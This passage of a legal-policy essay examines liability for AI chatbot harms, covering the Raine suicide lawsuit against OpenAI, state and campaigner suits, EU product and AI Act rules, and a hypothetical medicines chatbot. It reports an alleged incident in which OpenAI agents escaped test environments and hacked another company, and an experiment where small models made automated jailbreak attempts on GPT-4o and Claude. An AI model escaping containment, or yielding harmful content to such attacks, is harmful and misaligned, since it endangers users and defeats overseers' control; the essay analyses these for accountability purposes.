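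The plaintiffs also call the explanation about long conversations "a distraction". They say the real problem was that OpenAI removed a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the chatbot often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. A model with a perfect score on single messages could fail in this way because the test checked only that a reply was not unsafe. A reply with no warning and no mention of a helpline could pass.

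The plaintiffs point to tools OpenAI already had as evidence that a safer design was available. They allege that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted material, and that OpenAI's moderation software could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. The software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. A flag that no employee reads hardly gives a company actual knowledge, but a company that builds a detector and does nothing with its results can't easily claim that it had no way of knowing. The detector was also less dependable than its best score suggests. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports the allegation that it gave Adam's final photograph a self-harm risk of 0%.

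In October 2025, OpenAI said that its updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. A score above 95% can't rise by 50%, so the later tests were presumably harder. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so readers can't tell from the improvement how often the model still fails.

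The Raines' claims appear to be undecided. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, had filed a dozen earlier suits against OpenAI in California's courts, many of which now form a single coordinated proceeding.

### States, campaigners and the Senate

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and released one model after another with too little testing. Oregon sued on 17 November and wants at least $2 billion in damages (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). In a case about misleading claims, a private test result can matter even if the test was thorough, because it may contradict what the company told the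 public.

On 12 November 2026 four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Public Citizen announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs want a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they allege in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know they have "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

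Much of the alleged proof consists of statements by the companies and their leaders. The complaint cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". It also alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Amodei's estimate is evidence that a company foresees catastrophe in general, which is relevant to a request to prevent future harm but would help little in a claim by someone injured by a particular product. The July incident is more useful because it involved a specific kind of failure that developers can now test for.

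A bipartisan group of US senators has proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them or agents go rogue. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal offences usually require a guilty state of mind, so records of what a company's staff knew would probably matter even more than in a civil case.

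### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to keep learning. A developer can easily foresee that patients will write short messages, so a European court would have good reason to give the 55% result more weight than the 96% result. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later,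 so the October improvement to ChatGPT would not by itself prove that the August model was defective.

Injured people seldom have access to a developer's tests, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

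The directive also contains a state-of-knowledge defence, though member states may restrict it. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what this manufacturer knew. (A company that substantially modifies a product can itself count as the manufacturer.)

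The European defence is narrower than a defence to negligence. The developer of a model that fails on one misspelled brand name in five million conversations would probably not be negligent, because searching for the fault would cost far more than the harm. But existing methods could have found the fault, so the cost of the search alone would not establish the European defence. The developer would do better to argue that such a rare fault does not make the product defective.

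### Does liability discourage testing?

If test results can become evidence in court, developers may prefer not to have them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect companies' lawyers to push for less candor, because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm.

The objection would succeed if liability required actual knowledge. Suppose two developers sell the same flawed medicines model. One spends $20,000 on the test with short messages, finds the 45% failure rate and sells the model anyway. The other doesn't run the test. Under that rule, only the developer that tested would be liable, even though patients face the same danger from both.

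A duty to test removes this incentive to stay ignorant by making developers liable even if they never ran the test, because a reasonable developer would have run it. American negligence law already allows for such a duty, and the Raines rely on it when they allege that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o comprehensively before selling it.

However, developers still have some incentive not to test. VandeHei and Allen note that punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment, depend on whether a company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. Suppose each developer owes $1 million in compensation, and the one that knew of the danger and did nothing owes another $3 million in punitive damages. The one that didn't know still pays $3 million less. A developer that tests and spends $130,000 on the fix does better than either, so the incentive is a serious problem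 mainly when a fix is very expensive or nobody knows of one.

The duty to test also can't cover tests that nobody could reasonably demand, such as exploratory research that first reveals a new kind of failure. A developer that does this research has to act on what it finds, while a competitor that doesn't can say the danger was unknown, at least until someone publishes it. Lawmakers could keep the results of voluntary research out of court, much as California limits the use of later repairs as evidence. That would encourage research but deprive injured people of some of their best evidence. Reducing punitive damages for developers that promptly disclose a danger seems better, because victims would keep the evidence and their compensation.

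It is harder to prove what a test would have shown if the developer never ran it. A claimant's experts can run the test later, but only if the developer has kept the relevant version of the model and its settings. A duty to test therefore needs to come with a duty to keep the system, or at least enough records to reconstruct it.

Good records can also help a developer. Monroy argues in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, so companies should document how they control risks. A developer that tested short messages, found the problem and fixed it can show a jury what it did, while one that avoided testing can offer only its word that the failure was a surprise.

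## How responsibility divides among integrators, deployers and users

A developer's test records show how the model performed for the developer's own staff. A patient may instead use a chatbot that another firm built around the model and a clinic chose to offer. Evidence that the model can spot dangerous drug combinations doesn't establish that a patient can spot them with the model's help, or vice versa.

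### What a person can do with a model

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used a model identified relevant conditions far less often than the model did alone. Some of the loss came at the end of the conversation, when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which only 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7% correct, so people apparently could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Several participants mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer.

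A person can also do things with a model that the model can't do by itself. Suppose a model writes a working version of a program in one attempt out of ten. A programmer who can run the code and see whether it works can ask 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the programmer has about an 88% chance of getting at least one working version. Someone who can't run the code may not be able to tell which of the 20 versions work. Likewise, a model that fails a test of writing complete attack software may still give a skilled attacker the one step they were missing.

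A claim about what someone can do with a model therefore has to specify who the person is, what they know, and what scaffold they are using. The clinic offered its chatbot to patients, so the relevant evidence is about what patients can do with it, and a test in which pharmacists write the prompts only provides evidence about what pharmacists can do.

### The argument from control and foresight

Somebody has to find out what a finished system can do, and Riegler and colleagues argue that this duty should not fall on the model's developer alone. Their subject is cyberattack, but the argument is general:

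1. A measured capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test together.
2. The duty to assess a capability should fall on whoever controls the system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do.
3. Whoever builds a scaffold controls what it adds to the model and can foresee the result.
4. The model's developer cannot foresee everything that other people's scaffolds will bring out.
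5. Therefore the scaffold builder has a duty of assessment that the developer cannot discharge alone.

Nearly all of the success in their experiment with nine planted software flaws came from the scaffold, which supports premise 1. A second experiment shows how much results can depend on the test. Five copies of a small model, working together, made 225 attempts to get harmful content from GPT-4o and another 225 from Claude Sonnet 4. A language model judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successes, but one of the researchers read all of those replies and found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9% of the attacks as successes and the researcher counted 45.8%. A buyer that rejected every model the judge scored above 30% would have rejected both, although only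 GPT-4o had produced usable instructions. One person's judgement is weak evidence, but three automated graders with a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much worse.

Events in June 2026 also illustrate Premise 1. The US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. Anthropic understood the reason to be a technique that essentially meant asking a model to read some software and fix its flaws. Riegler and colleagues point out that this finding concerned a model with a particular prompt and task, but the restriction applied to the models themselves. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

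Premise 2 is a moral claim, so no experiment can establish it. Riegler and colleagues defend it mainly by pointing to laws that already follow the same principle. One is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer that builds other people's components into a product must check them with due diligence and is responsible for the security of the whole. The premise is plausible because a duty achieves little if the person who has it can't affect the outcome. But the party in control may not be the one able to foresee the harm. An integrator controls the scaffold, while only the developer may know where the model tends to fail. In such cases it seems best to split the duty, requiring the integrator to investigate and the developer to share what it knows.

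Riegler and colleagues in effect accept this division, because they leave the developer with duties of its own. It should publish its results as a lower bound and disclose the prompts, tools and effort behind them. It should monitor models that customers reach through its servers. If it plans to publish a model's parameters, it should first test what others could elicit, because it will have no control afterwards. Independent evaluators should also get the resources to run tests that the developer can't.

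Premise 4 can also be used to argue against the paper's position. If developers can't foresee what other people will get out of a model, restricting access looks like the safest policy. Riegler and colleagues agree that restriction is a reasonable hedge, but call it necessary but insufficient. Once a model is released, its developer also can't control whatever it failed to measure. This reply is strongest for models with published parameters, since a developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

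Riegler and colleagues also concede that restrictions gain some time, but less than policymakers hope. Anthropic announced a restricted model with advanced hacking skills on 7 April 2026. By 30 April, AISI had reported that another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's. Riegler and colleagues accept that good scaffolds take expertise, so an ordinary attacker who lacks a leading model can't make up for it with a scaffold. But they answer that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once it is published.

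Criminals who build scaffolds will ignore any duty to assess them. The paper accepts this and places the duty on evaluators, integrators, security testers and buyers who report capability figures or rely on them. The duty is only to measure properly, and the paper explicitly leaves it to regulators to decide who should compensate the injured. It does not claim that the duty would be easy to enforce. It also leaves open who should define "actionable harm", a term for which its own graders drew the line in different places. The argument needs only a short extension to cover the clinic, because the integrator relied on the developer's 96% figure when it sold the chatbot.

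### Supply chains in which nobody sees the whole

An integrator that wants to meet this duty may still know very little about the parts it has put together. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond them. The developer in the clinic case knows it sells to a software firm, but may not know that the firm's customers include clinics or that patients type on their phones. The clinic may not know which model it is using.

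*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own standing instructions to a model but sees only the ones it wrote. The developer might tell the model to keep its answers short, and the integrator might tell it to answer the question before anything else. Each instruction is sensible, but together they could lead the model to leave out a warning.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the organisation that uses an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' parts work together. They propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the system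 primarily responsible. They call that organisation the "user" and the integrator the "deployer". Primary responsibility would be demanding for the clinic, which probably has the least technical skill of the three companies, but only the clinic decides whether patients see the chatbot.

Large suppliers offer small customers non-negotiable standard terms, which typically disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the service. Cobbe and colleagues argue that accountability should follow who actually controls what, whatever the contract says. They cite European data protection law, in which the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly given the facts more weight than the documents. The court has held companies responsible for processing they influenced even when they could not access the personal data, though usually not for stages they had no influence over. It has also held that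 using someone else's platform does not excuse a company from responsibility.

Cobbe and colleagues also doubt that risk assessment suits such chains, because often nobody knows enough about both how the model was made and how people will use it. This seems too pessimistic about the clinic. The integrator can type short messages into the finished chatbot and count the warnings without knowing how the developer trained the model. A test of the finished product covers every supplier's contribution at once. But without knowledge of the parts, the integrator will struggle to explain a failure or predict when it might return. Earlier results may also no longer hold after the developer updates the model, so integrators need notice of updates and have to repeat their tests.

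*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have documented few of the actual relationships between firms, so it is hard to say how common these problems are.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to "providers", roughly those who develop a model or system and put it on the market under their own name. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. In the clinic case, the developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the integrator is the provider of the system. The clinic is a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the patient has no role under the Act.

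These roles can change if the system is "high-risk", a legal category with much stricter rules. Chatbots that give patients advice about medicines may well fall into it. Under Article 25, a deployer or any other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
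- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A clinic that relabelled a high-risk chatbot as its own would thus take on the provider's duties, although the Act lets contracts allocate them differently when a system is relabelled. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes amendments made in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is reasonable for a company whose customers ignore its instructions, but it would also let a company that expects them to do so avoid telling them what it knows.

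A developer that supplies only the model falls under a different paragraph. It must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that release tools or components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

This division of responsibility is not yet settled in practice. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

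A separate rule covers companies that modify a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes the provider of a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models that pose systemic risks is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. A scaffold uses no training compute, so an integrator could raise the chatbot's success rate on vague messages from 25% to 90% by connecting it to patients' records, or lower it to zero with a bad filter, without getting any closer to the threshold.

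### Where scaffold builders fall

Riegler and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act has no clear place for whoever builds a scaffold. They argue that treating anyone who puts an AI system into service as a provider does not close this gap, because many builders use their scaffolds only to test models and never bring them to market. Article 25's rule on modification applies only to high-risk systems already on the market, and a general-purpose model may not be one. Integrators' duties under the Act mostly concern information and do not require them to assess which dangerous abilities a scaffold brings out.

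How convincing this is depends on the builder. The integrator in the clinic case sells a finished chatbot under its own name, so it is an ordinary provider of an AI system. A firm that sells only a scaffold, which clinics then connect to a model of their choice, is harder to classify. If the combined system is high-risk, the firm is a supplier and must agree in writing to help, unless it gives the scaffold away under an open-source licence. A laboratory that builds a powerful scaffold for its own tests may have no role at all. The gap is real, but it is widest for research and free software, and narrow for commercial products like the clinic's chatbot.

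### Who answers to the injured person

Unlike those rules, which determine who has to satisfy a regulator, the EU's Product Liability Directive determines who has to pay an injured person. Its Article 8(2) similarly treats a party as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The integrator can be liable without this rule because it already manufactures the chatbot, so the rule matters more to a clinic that alters the chatbot after buying it.

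A Canadian case shows that a company gains little by blaming its chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked in the reply explained that the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

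In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded a customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

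The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. The airline was responsible to its customers because it had offered them the chatbot, whatever it might later claim from a supplier. The tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot or what it could have done under better conditions. By the same reasoning, the clinic couldn't defend itself against its patient by saying that the chatbot, or the integrator, had given the advice. The patient would still have to prove more than Moffatt did, including that carelessness caused a physical injury.

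### "You prompted it badly"

Companies can also blame the user, sometimes rightly. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) argues that users have a duty to be open to being wrong, ask the model about uncertainty, check its sources, avoid deceptive framing, and give it only tasks that suit it. Its example is a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then presents the answer as an objective review. That user is at fault, even if the model also invented references and an institution published the text without checking it.

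It is fair to blame users for a bad prompt when they had the missing information, had reason to know that the system needed it, and could easily have provided it. A pharmacist trained to use the chatbot has little excuse for leaving the list of medicines blank, and a patient who is asked "Do you take any other medicines?" has little excuse for typing "none" to save time. In many legal systems, a court could then reduce the patient's compensation. If it found the patient 20% at fault for a $50,000 injury, the patient would get $40,000.

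The patient with the sore back had the relevant information but no reason to think it mattered, because the patient didn't know that blood thinners and painkillers can be a dangerous combination. The chatbot was supposed to supply that knowledge. Germani and Spitale say that when users lack knowledge, the burden shifts towards the design of the system, including how it finds information and helps people check it. They also reject the idea of the skilled prompter as a wizard who can unlock a model's full potential, because they think it encourages people to polish their prompts instead of building the knowledge and judgement they need to evaluate the answers.

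The evidence about ordinary users supports shifting the burden away from them. About half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely began with an incomplete message, and a company can't call it misuse when half of its users do the same thing. One participant, whom a chatbot told to lie down in a dark room despite symptoms of bleeding around the brain, had made no mistake that a layperson could have noticed. Anyone who blames a user should be able to say what the user should have typed and how they could have known to type it.

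Deployers often tell users to check a model's answers, but they seldom know whether users can. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 11 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's output helps people verify it. Bean and colleagues did see some participants steer a conversation away from the model's errors. But a warning to "consult a professional" is a weak defence for a clinic that deploys a model, because its patients could reasonably think they were already consulting one.

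### The clinic case in three variations

Who is most to blame for the patient's bleeding depends on what each company knew and changed. In the first variation, the developer tells the integrator that every test prompt included a full history. In the second, the developer advertises the 96% result but hides the fact that the prompts included full histories. In the third, the developer is open about its tests and the integrator adds an opening question about other medicines, but the clinic removes the question because patients find it tedious.

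| Party | Conditions disclosed | Conditions hidden | History question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little blame | Most of the blame | Little or none |
| Integrator | Most of the blame | Some, for not testing its product | Some, if it gave no reason to keep the question |
| Clinic | Some, if it knew the conditions | Little, until its records show the problem | Most of the blame |
| Patient | None | None | None |

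If the developer disclosed the test conditions, the integrator knows that the 96% result depends on full histories, yet it designed a text box that doesn't ask for them. The integrator therefore has both the control and the foresight that Riegler and colleagues look for. The developer has done much of what it should if it put the condition where customers would read it. If it had also tested short messages and found the 45% failure rate, it would have to disclose that result too.

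The information also has to reach the clinic. If the integrator mentions only the 96% in its brochure, it has done to the clinic what the developer does to everyone in the second variation.

If the developer hid the conditions of its evaluation, it deserves most of the blame, because it caused the others' ignorance. A contract that makes customers responsible for testing would not change that. The integrator is also partly to blame. It could reasonably expect the model to perform better than it did, but it should not have assumed that its own text box would work. Testing the box with a few typical messages would have revealed the fault. The clinic has a good excuse at first, because it relied on two companies with more expertise, but that excuse weakens as its own records accumulate.

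**History question removed.** Here the clinic made the system worse. Suppose 80% of patients answered the question fully and the rest skipped it. With the success rates of 90% for full messages and 25% for vague ones, a patient who wrote a vague message would have had a 77% chance of a warning:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%

Without the question, the chance of a warning is 25%. These figures also bear on whether the clinic caused the injury, which civil courts usually decide by asking what is more likely than not. Of every 100 patients who write vague messages about a dangerous combination, 75 now get no warning. With the question, only 23 would have got none, so at least 52 of those 75, or 69%, would have been warned. The optional form discussed earlier raised the chance of a warning only to 57.5%, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 43%. A patient could therefore more easily prove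 that removing the question caused the harm than that failing to add the form did. In either case, a court would also want to know whether the patient would have heeded a warning.

The integrator's share of responsibility depends on how the clinic removed the question. If the integrator explained why the question was there and the clinic's staff rewrote the software to remove it, the clinic has probably made a substantial modification and could count as a manufacturer under the Directive. If the integrator provided a switch labelled "skip introductory questions", it foresaw the change and designed a product that any customer could make dangerous with one click, though the clinic should still have asked what the questions were for.
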